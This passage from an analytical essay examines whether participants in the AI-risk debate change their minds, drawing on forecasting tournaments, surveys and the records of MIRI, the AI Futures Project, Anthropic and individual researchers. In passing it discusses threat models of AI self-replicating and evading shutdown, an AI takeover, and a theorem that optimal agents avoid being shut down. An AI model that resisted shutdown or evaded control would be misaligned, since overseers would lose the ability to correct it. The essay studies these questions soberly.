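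Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is not the main cause of the dispute. They call their evidence for this moderate in one part of the report and strong in another. Moderate seems more accurate, because the researchers judged the similarity of the lists themselves. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. A person can also restate an argument correctly without appreciating how strong it is.

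Even so, the result counts against the view that sceptics would worry if they read the literature. These sceptics were paid to read it, spent a median of 80 hours doing so, and ended with an estimate of 0.12 percent.

### What they said would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. The participants and moderators proposed about 250 candidates, and the institute collected forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, participants estimated the probability of an event, usually by 2030, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if that event happened.

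Rosenberg and colleagues use a made-up crux to show how informative the best question was for the median concerned participant. In the example, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of some reassuring event by 2030 at 20 percent. Her estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rise to 29.7 percent if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average to her current one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

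A fall of 19 points would be a dramatic change of mind, but she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she will instead become slightly more worried. On the institute's logarithmic measure of information, learning the answer would remove only about 5 percent of her uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen. An observer who found her at 29.7 percent in 2030 might think she ignores evidence, even though she would have changed her estimate exactly as she had said she would.

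The sceptics could consistently expect even less change in their estimates. Someone at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ending up at 1 percent or higher, because a 10 percent chance of 1 percent already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent. A sceptic's expectation that she will change her mind very little is therefore not a sign of entrenchment. The relevant question is whether her evidence justified such a low figure in the first place.

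The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. The median concerned participant thought this 25 percent likely, and the median sceptic thought it 1 percent likely.

Two participants with the aliases Yael and Blake illustrate how the answer would affect a typical pair of opponents. Yael began at 22.9 percent and would rise to 30.5 percent if the testers found these abilities, or fall to 19.4 percent if they did not. Blake began at 0.20 percent and would hardly move either way. A positive finding would widen the gap between them from about 23 percentage points to 30, and a negative one would narrow it to 19. Given how likely the pair thought each result was, the gap would shrink on average by about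 one point, or roughly 5 percent.

This small convergence depends on the dangerous abilities not appearing. Many concerned participants had in effect said they would worry slightly less if they saw no such abilities by 2030, and anyone can check later whether they do. The median sceptic said she would raise her estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if the abilities did appear, a tenfold increase that would still leave her far below where the concerned participants began.

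### Waiting for one's own side to move

The most informative crux with a 2030 deadline for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' crux was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. The concerned group's crux was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say their estimates had halved. The median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6 percent if that happened.

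Neither group cared as much about the other's authorities as about its own. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said the result would not affect their estimate. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on balance widen the disagreement, because the concerned participant would probably see no such change among the safety researchers and become more worried, while the sceptic's estimate would stay the same.

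This looks like the group loyalty that Kahan describes, but it could also be a reasonable inference. If people whose judgement you trust all change their minds, they have probably seen something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the likelier explanation, but admit that they cannot separate it from deference to one's circle. Both would produce the same answers on a questionnaire. Researchers could distinguish them by telling participants that their peers had changed their minds and also showing them everything the peers had seen. Participants who only wanted the information should then pay much less attention to their peers.

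### Events that could count for either side

Some events that people often argue about were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group said her estimate would not change if American economic growth averaged 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the government began requiring tests of AI systems before release.

Participants did care about a much bigger boom, in which the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, but they disagreed about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would prove that people could control very powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both groups included people of each opinion. If the boom comes, almost anyone who has not written down their interpretation beforehand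 will be able to present it as confirming what they always thought.

Writing it down may not be enough, because these conditional forecasts were unstable. One question was about two separate incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes on it, the concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37 percent for existential catastrophe if this happened. After about an hour on a version of the same question, their median was 17 percent, below where they had started. Perhaps on reflection they expected the deaths to frighten governments into action.

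The concerned participants also misjudged what would change their estimates. They mostly said that particular AI policies would have little effect, but three of them then became less worried because of the political response to GPT-4. The psychologists who predicted their own reactions to replication studies were more accurate, but their task was easier because they knew they would be given a single number and what it would measure.

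### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues explain the disagreement most fully through differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future usually fail, while the concerned participants started from the fate of other species after humans arrived. This fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that few of the root disagreements in podcast interviews were about values.

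The two groups differed partly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group). Their median probabilities of a severe bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being, were also close, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group.

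A second explanation is burden of proof. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For sceptics, it was that humans would die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while for concerned people, it was that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves. One participant observed that sceptics multiply together the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while concerned people do the same for the steps needed for survival. With five steps, each with a probability of 50 percent, the first method gives a chance of extinction of about 3 percent and the second gives about 97 percent. This can happen without bias on either side, but at least one side has left something out, such as how the steps depend on each other.

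The third explanation is social influence, but the answers about peers are weak evidence for it at best. The fourth is what the report calls non-epistemic factors, meaning motives unrelated to the truth. These include the sunk costs and threatened reputations discussed in earlier sections. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility and cite research on motivated reasoning, but they did not measure anyone's motives.

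These explanations all predict the study's result, so the result does not favor one over another. One superforecaster might distrust long theoretical arguments because most of them have failed, while another might be embarrassed to alarm his fellow superforecasters. Both could read the essays, summarize them fairly and stay at 0.1 percent. Telling them apart would require information about what each stood to lose, or an experiment that varied those stakes.

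Recruitment also limits what the project can show. The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, which left out anyone who had already changed their mind and settled in the middle. It also preferred people who would argue in good faith, so the participants may have been more open than the public advocates on either side. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading, but the concerned group had no matching course of sceptical reading. The project was therefore a better test of whether sceptics are persuaded by the case for alarm than of the reverse.

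Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters who had not built careers on denying that AI is dangerous, and they did not represent people who dismiss the risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Their estimates barely changed, so people can evidently hold steady low estimates without a large investment in the subject. The concerned group, which included people who worked professionally on AI safety, changed their estimates more, in both percentage points and odds, and became less alarmed. This is weak evidence against the idea that professional investment keeps people from changing their minds, because the group was 11 hand-picked people and the news that spring happened to reassure several of them.

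### How the near-term forecasts turned out

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 169 participants in its 2022 tournament on 38 of the 172 questions, all with answers known by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 38 questions covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Overall, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well.

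The superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance. About one in 43 forecasts made at 2.3 percent should come true, so this one miss does not discredit the superforecasters. But together with a central estimate that was ten years late, it suggests that they had underestimated the pace of progress.

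The institute wanted to know whether accuracy on near-term questions was related to beliefs about long-run risk. The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate, at least on the full set of questions. This comparison does not show whether the better forecasters within each group were more or less worried. Even a clear pattern within the groups would be hard to use, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and accuracy about solar power or test scores is weak evidence of good judgment about whether people can control a very capable system.

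Equal scores are evidence against the claim that one group was too closed-minded to forecast at all, but they don't rule out a bias only on the long-run question, where nobody gets feedback.

The 2023 project suggests that the superforecasters had little reason, by their own estimates, to become much more worried after the olympiad. One crux was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned participants did (20 percent against 10), but their median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it did not. A sceptic who remains unworried by AI's later successes in mathematics is therefore responding as the typical sceptic in the project said she would, not changing her criteria afterwards. One could still argue that she was wrong to give mathematics so little weight.

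### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a much shorter attempt at persuasion. Nate Soares, who spoke at Harvard in March 2026, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the five safety researchers in the concerned group's crux. He gave a 13-minute talk, answered objections from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department in a longer conversation, and then took questions from the audience.

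About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from about 51 to 57 percent. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
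|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The more people already knew, the less the evening raised their estimates. Good reasoning would produce this pattern, since a newcomer was hearing most of the arguments for the first time and an expert might have heard them all. Entrenchment would produce it too, and the survey cannot distinguish experts who had already weighed the arguments properly from those who had stopped listening years ago.

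Only two experts changed their answers, and both moved down. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, two movers would both go down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the objections raised in the conversation, and rightly call the result tentative. The middle answer ranges were also 20 points wide, so an expert who went from 45 to 55 percent would appear in the table as unchanged.

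The evidence from the newcomers also has limits. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, knew what the speaker wanted them to think, and may have felt some pressure to say it even in an anonymous poll. No comparison audience heard a sceptic instead. The people with little prior knowledge also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after roughly an hour of hearing mainly from one side's advocate.

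Repeating the survey at several such events, including some with sceptical speakers, would be useful. A single audience can reasonably be impressed by arguments that are better than it expected. But if every audience moved towards the speaker's view, the shifts would be predictable in a way that standard Bayesian assumptions rule out.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field found that experts who knew more of the vocabulary of AI safety tended to worry more. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.23 that accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI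 off, compared with 41 percent of those who did not know the term.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That could be right, but worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary than people who think the subject silly. Something else could also cause both familiarity and worry. For example, joining a circle of friends who work on AI safety would teach someone the terms and expose her to the group's opinions.

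The make-up of the sample adds to the difficulty. About 9 percent of respondents were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for the academics and industry staff. If the safety researchers scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 1.2, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.22 even with no connection between familiarity and concern among the other experts. A small number of people who chose a career in safety could therefore have produced nearly all of the observed relationship.

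The survey also included a small experiment, which is better suited to testing cause. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article on AI that did not discuss catastrophe. Afterwards, opinions had shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews and possible defensiveness. A simpler explanation is that reading a short excerpt for a few minutes should not change an expert's mind. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

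Together with the other two studies, this somewhat weakens the theory that people are sceptical of AI risk because they do not know the arguments. Newcomers who chose to hear Soares became more worried, but sceptics who studied the arguments for weeks did not. Exposure may matter mainly for people who have not yet formed a view, which would make early encounters with the subject unusually important and later debates between veterans rather unproductive.

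### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a longitudinal panel, asking the same people questions about AI repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. This makes it possible to distinguish changes of mind from changes in who responds, which is hard to do with separate surveys. Suppose a survey in one year reaches 50 people who put the risk at 10 percent and 50 who put it at 2 percent, and the next year's survey reaches 70 of the first kind and 30 of the second. The average rises from 6 to 7.6 percent even if nobody has changed their mind, and the rise could be misreported as experts growing more worried.

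Tracking individuals also reveals changes that cancel out across a group. Nine of the 11 sceptics in the 2023 project revised their estimates, some up and some down. As a group they appeared almost unchanged, with a higher median and a lower mean.

Two measurements are often too few to show whether someone's belief has changed. If a person puts the risk from AI at 15 percent in spring and 10 percent in autumn, she may have learned something, or she may have been gloomier in spring. A third and fourth answer help, because a real revision tends to outlast a mood. Repeated answers can also show who reacted to a particular event, such as a new model or an alarming test result, and whether they went back to their old view a few months later.

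Public statements can't replace a panel. Several well-known people have announced new dates for the arrival of advanced AI, but people choose which changes of mind to announce, and a panel also records the embarrassing ones. However, the panel has to retain its members. Researchers need to hear from people who decide the danger was imaginary and move on to other work, but these people are also the most likely to stop answering emails about AI.

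### The missing measurement

None of these studies tests whether people who have invested more in a view of AI risk update less. Such a test would compare changes in belief with years spent on the subject, the share of income that depends on it, or how publicly people have committed themselves. Field recorded years of professional experience in machine learning but reports no comparison between those years and changes in belief after reading. Kestin and Soares asked about occupation and familiarity. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report gives the hours people spent on the project but not the years they had already spent on the subject.

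Familiarity with AI risk is a poor proxy for investment in a view of it, so the Harvard data would put some people in the wrong order for a study of entrenchment. A retired engineer who has read everything about AI risk but has no stake in the answer would count as more experienced than a fundraiser at a safety charity who has read little but whose salary depends on the answer.

Even a direct measure of years of involvement would be hard to interpret, because veterans should react less to arguments they have already heard. A fair test would use evidence new to everyone and compare people who started with the same credence and knowledge but had different amounts at stake. It would also need far more participants than the 2023 project had. With 11 people in each group, researchers would reliably detect only a difference of well over one standard deviation. They would need about 100 in each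 group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations four times out of five. Researchers may struggle to find that many people who have defended one view in public for a decade and would agree to take part, so the best available evidence about the most committed people is still what they have said and done on the record.

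## The record of the alarmed camp

Members of the alarmed camp argue in public and often attach numbers and dates to their beliefs, so anyone can check what they have revised. It is harder to tell whether they should have revised more, because little that has happened so far bears directly on their main claim.

### Why the main claim is hard to refute

In their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Their claim is about systems that do not exist yet, so a year in which nobody builds one is not evidence against it.

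Short-range forecasts are easier to test. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes one by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris from November 2026. He gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would have killed or enslaved his readers, or otherwise ended normal life. An observer who gives equal credence to that view and to the view that the risk is close to zero should lower her credence in the alarming view from 50 to 44 percent after one uneventful year. If Shlegeris repeated the forecast every November and nothing happened for five years, her credence should fall to 25 percent.

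People in the camp can also move a predicted date and keep the conclusion. This is often correct, since slow progress is a reason to change the date but has little bearing on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. But someone who has said "in about ten years" for thirty years has a poor forecasting method, even if each postponement seemed reasonable at the time.

Many people in the alarmed camp also earn their living from concern about AI, but their incentive may be more specific than to stay concerned, because many safety jobs are at AI companies. Some members of the camp suspect colleagues at these companies of settling on the convenient view that AI is dangerous enough to need safety researchers but not so dangerous that the companies should stop building it. Similarly, a researcher who enjoys machine learning has a motive to conclude that more machine learning research is the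 best way to make AI safe.

### An institute founded to build AI

Yudkowsky was 20 when he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he concluded that intelligence does not bring good values, and that the machine he had hoped to build would probably have killed everyone. He described the mistake in a series of essays in 2008.

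He had no degree and no other career, so he had a lot to lose by admitting that the institute's original purpose was a disaster. But he didn't have to close the institute. He kept it and the belief that superhuman AI would decide humanity's future, and changed his mind about whether that future would be good.

The institute turned to the mathematics of safe AI. In 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its plans still included building such a system itself with a small team. In December 2020 it announced that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that it would look for another strategy. In early 2024 it put policy and public advocacy ahead of research, aiming for an international halt to advanced AI development. The book was published in September 2025.

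MIRI's leaders grew more pessimistic as their research failed. This was reasonable if success would have reassured them, though critics might see it as a view that no result can weaken. How much more pessimistic they should have become depends on how much more likely failure was if the problem was extremely hard. Suppose a small team would fail with probability 0.95 if making AI safe were extremely hard, and 0.85 if it were only moderately hard. Its failure should then raise an observer's credence that the problem is extremely hard from 50 percent to just 53 percent.

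The failure is also evidence that MIRI chose the wrong approach. It had mostly used logic and decision theory to study idealized reasoners, while others built powerful systems by training neural networks on human text.

Those networks produced a second piece of awkward evidence. In its early writings, MIRI had stressed how hard it would be to tell a machine what humans value. By 2023 GPT-4 could give sensible answers to most everyday moral questions, and the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's leaders should therefore be less worried. They replied that they had always expected a clever machine to understand what people want, and doubted only that it would care. Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI employee, drew that distinction in a 2013 essay, so MIRI did not invent it to explain away GPT-4. Still, a reader of the older work could fairly have thought that describing human values was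 a hard part of the problem. That part now looks easier, which should make such a reader at least slightly more hopeful.

Someone who suspects entrenchment would point out that MIRI has changed its reasons and plans several times while continuing to consider AI risk the most important subject in the world. It is also hard to name a result since the early 2000s that made its leaders less worried.

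The strongest evidence on the other side is MIRI's 2020 announcement that its 2017 research had failed. MIRI had kept most of that research private, so outsiders could not have seen it fail. In the reputation model of Kanodia and colleagues, a manager in that position conceals the failure and carries on. MIRI instead told its donors about the failure and stopped the research. Its leaders would find it harder to retreat from their present position, because they have defended it in a best-selling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

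### Forecasts with a year in the title

Daniel Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 blog post that imagined the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the date on the post could have taken it for a slightly garbled history of those years. OpenAI hired him, and he left in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

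One group moved its forecasts later and then earlier, even though putting a year in its paper's title gave it an obvious reason to defend that year.

| Published | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that codes better than the best humans | 2027 to 2028 in the model; 2030 for the forecaster Eli Lifland |
| December 2025 | The same | 2032 in the model |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human coders | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, who had previously said late 2029 |
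| November 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human researchers | 2027 for every author |

The milestones differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Because replacing researchers is harder than replacing coders, the authors' views changed more between April and November 2026 than the table suggests.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast date for full automation of coding three to five years later. The forecasters said the change came more from improvements to their model than from new evidence, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. A sceptic could reply that if modelling choices can move the answer by several years, the forecasters can choose the answer. They admit that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses, and in August 2026 they acknowledged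 that they might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views.

In December 2025, eight months after publishing the scenario AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues accepted a later date than the one in its title, though it was less convenient for them. Kokotajlo wrote that their forecasting model clashed with his sense of where things were heading and that his intuitions were probably wrong.

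The project also graded its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The scenario's year of rapid change starts 21 months after publication and ends about a year later. At 65 percent of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario would then be wrong about what happens in 2027, but its forecast of speed compares well with that of the superforecasters, who expected AI to win gold at the mathematics olympiad ten years later than it did.

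The forecasts moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then abruptly earlier in November. METR, the group that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

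They published this figure themselves and looked for the fault in the model. People protecting a reputation for foresight could instead have announced that they had been right in the first place, although the subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, comes close to that.

Their new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate of overall acceleration, which is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3 and AI's share were still 80 percent, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2. The forecast also assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown", a sensible but vague condition. If a company delays one model by three months and human researchers still have jobs at the end of 2027, the authors and their critics will probably disagree about whether the forecast failed.

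Their recommendation has changed much less than their forecast dates. In the summer of 2026, when their forecasts were still later, they published a plan for reaching superintelligence slowly, around 2040, under an international agreement. In November they called for an urgent pause or slowdown. These positions are consistent if they think nobody will be ready by either 2027 or 2032. But this means evidence about speed can only change how urgent their advice is, and it would take evidence that people can control such systems to change the advice itself.

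### After GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after months of extravagant promises, and it disappointed many users. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for AI that can do whatever humans can.

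Later that year, a journalist interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, most of them had moved their predicted dates slightly later and were as committed as before. Some were relieved, including the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who said, "Thank God we have more time." The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI would be an enormous problem if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

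A critic could object that these answers make a disappointing model irrelevant. Whether that is fair depends on what each person had said before. Russell's best-known book on the subject argues that machines pursuing fixed objectives would be hard to control, and this argument doesn't depend on when such machines arrive. A delay of a year or two also makes little difference to someone whose forecast spans 30 years. Someone who had demanded emergency measures because AGI was two years away would owe a better explanation. The journalist chose prominent advocates, so the interviews can't show how many lesser-known people GPT-5 had reassured.

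Some members of the camp changed their forecasts substantially. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible and it hadn't happened. He considered raising his probability for 2033 because the year had strengthened the case for extrapolating a fast trend, but he judged this reason too weak to outweigh the others.

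A compilation made in spring 2026 tracks people who had published at least two dated forecasts of AGI with some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024 most moved their dates earlier. During 2025 nearly everyone who changed their forecast moved it later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026 everyone who made a change moved their dates earlier. The compiler had to round dates, guess some ranges and treat differing definitions of AGI as equivalent, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

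These people revised their dates rather than simply defending them, but the dates moved together. They may have been responding to the same models or to one another, and the compilation can't separate the two explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could help by recording what each person thought before hearing from the others.

The August 2025 verdict did not last. By November 2026 METR had reported the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that several well-known people had by then moved their predicted dates sharply earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had once argued against Yudkowsky that the transition to powerful AI would be fairly gradual, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics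 remained.

The advocates who barely reacted to GPT-5 were therefore right that one disappointing release was weak evidence about the trend, but faster progress does not show that they were right about the danger. Anyone who refused to treat a slow year as evidence against an AI catastrophe should not treat a fast year as evidence for one, except to the extent that faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

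### Changing one's mind in each direction

Holden Karnofsky became more alarmed about AI. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and in May 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute explaining why he would not recommend it to donors. He found its arguments speculative and thought it had achieved little. He also thought it had overlooked a safer kind of AI that would work as a tool. A map application, for example, calculates a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

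By 2016 he had publicly changed his mind about the importance of the risk, and Open Philanthropy, the funder he then ran, made it a priority. He attributed the change largely to years of discussion with people who had studied the question, and to finding that specialists elsewhere didn't have the strong counterarguments he had expected. He kept some of his doubts about MIRI. When Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 that year, it also published serious reservations about the quality of the institute's research.

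Changing his mind hurt Karnofsky's pride somewhat but did not threaten his livelihood, since GiveWell's income had never depended on AI being harmless. He also moved towards the opinion of the people around him, in a community where colleagues were often friends and housemates. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that he lived with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. Social influence could have produced the same change of mind as good arguments from well-informed friends.

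The OpenAI grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. Some critics within the alarmed camp count the grant among the camp's worst mistakes, because they think it helped to start a race. On their account, he corrected one error and soon made another with much more money behind it. His change of mind in 2016 was admirable, but it did not guarantee good judgement in 2017, and it gave him a new position to become invested in.

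Alex Turner moved partway in the other direction. His doctoral research produced one of the few theorems in a field that had relied mostly on informal argument. He and his co-authors proved in 2021 that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most goals is to keep options open. Suppose, for example, that an agent can shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best serves its goal, staying on is the best choice nine times out of ten. Many people took the theorem as mathematical support for the claim that advanced AI would seek power.

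Turner came to think that he and others had drawn too much from the theorem. It concerns perfect decision-makers and counts possible goals, but training produces one particular network, which is not a perfect decision-maker and whose goal is not picked at random. In 2022 he argued that reward during training strengthens whatever behaviour led to it and need not become the system's goal. By 2024 he was saying that many of the standard arguments for AI catastrophe were wrong, including some that relied on his own work.

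He changed his opinion of how far the theorem applied to real systems, and he gave reasons that anyone can check. The theorem itself remains true. He went on working on AI safety, at Google DeepMind, and did not conclude that advanced AI was harmless.

He had less to lose than it might seem. By 2022 he was developing a rival theory, in which trained systems acquire many separate drives that depend on context, so he could drop the old argument and still have expertise to offer. His salary also never depended on the theorem's importance. A safety researcher who decided that the whole field was unnecessary would have more to lose, and that change of mind would be more informative.

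People who had relied on Turner's theorem were in a position rather like that of participants debriefed in the firefighter experiment, because a coauthor of the theorem had told them that it did not support their view. Anyone who had become more worried because of the theorem, and who accepted his criticism, should have become less worried. People who had been just as worried before 2021 did not have this reason to become less worried.

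### Anthropic and its promises

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that if others will build powerful AI anyway, it is better for careful developers to be at the frontier, where they can study the most capable systems and influence the industry. The company has different incentives from a safety charity, because its investors and staff profit from building the technology and would lose the most if the company concluded that nobody should build it.

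The company at first made some sacrifices for caution. It held back its first Claude model in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up a race. In September 2023 it published a policy promising to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that a pause by one careful developer would leave AI development to less careful ones. It promised regular public reports on risk instead. Karnofsky, who had joined the company in 2025, publicly defended the change.

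Critics also accuse Anthropic of giving the impression that it would not push the frontier forward, and of trying to weaken SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. METR's estimate is also about Anthropic. The company's founders feared the acceleration that is now happening there and alarming the AI Futures Project.

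On the entrenchment reading, the company was founded on the argument that someone worse would otherwise do it. The same argument then justified weakening the company's main promise, and it could justify weakening the next one. If the argument holds in every circumstance, nothing the company or its rivals did could show that the thesis was mistaken.

Anthropic can answer that it made its 2023 promise partly in the hope that others would follow, and that some did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable policies within a year. But governments did not turn such policies into binding rules for everyone, and a promise meant as an example to others makes less sense if few will match it. A sensible organization changes its plan when the plan's assumptions fail, but a company looking for an excuse would give the same explanation.

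In an online exchange about whether Anthropic could have arranged a slowdown with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried, a critic of the company guessed a chance of about 10 percent. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind guessed 1 or 2 percent, citing commercial pressure, antitrust law and the number of other companies that would have to agree. Both still thought it reasonable to hire a team of professional negotiators to try. If the stakes are anything like those Anthropic describes, a 1 percent chance would easily justify the salaries. A serious attempt that failed would also be much better evidence for the company's thesis than a prediction of failure.

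Anthropic has revised its promises far more than its beliefs. It still says that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it still builds such systems. The record therefore shows little sign that the company is entrenched in its view of the danger, but gives more reason to ask whether it is entrenched in its strategy.

### The comparison with doomsday groups

Critics have long compared the alarmed camp to a religious sect awaiting the end of the world. Wennerberg, who takes no position on whether the forecasts are true, calls its members "prophets of doom" and finds it odd that people who think extinction may be close respond with careful prose and charts. In their place, he says, he would be out of his mind with fear. However, their calm is poor evidence of insincerity, since surgeons also discuss death calmly.

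The comparison gets its scientific authority mainly from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted a great flood for December 21, 1954, and said that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning, she announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had previously avoided publicity then set out to win converts. The book's account became the classic illustration of cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their actions, and try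 to reduce that discomfort.

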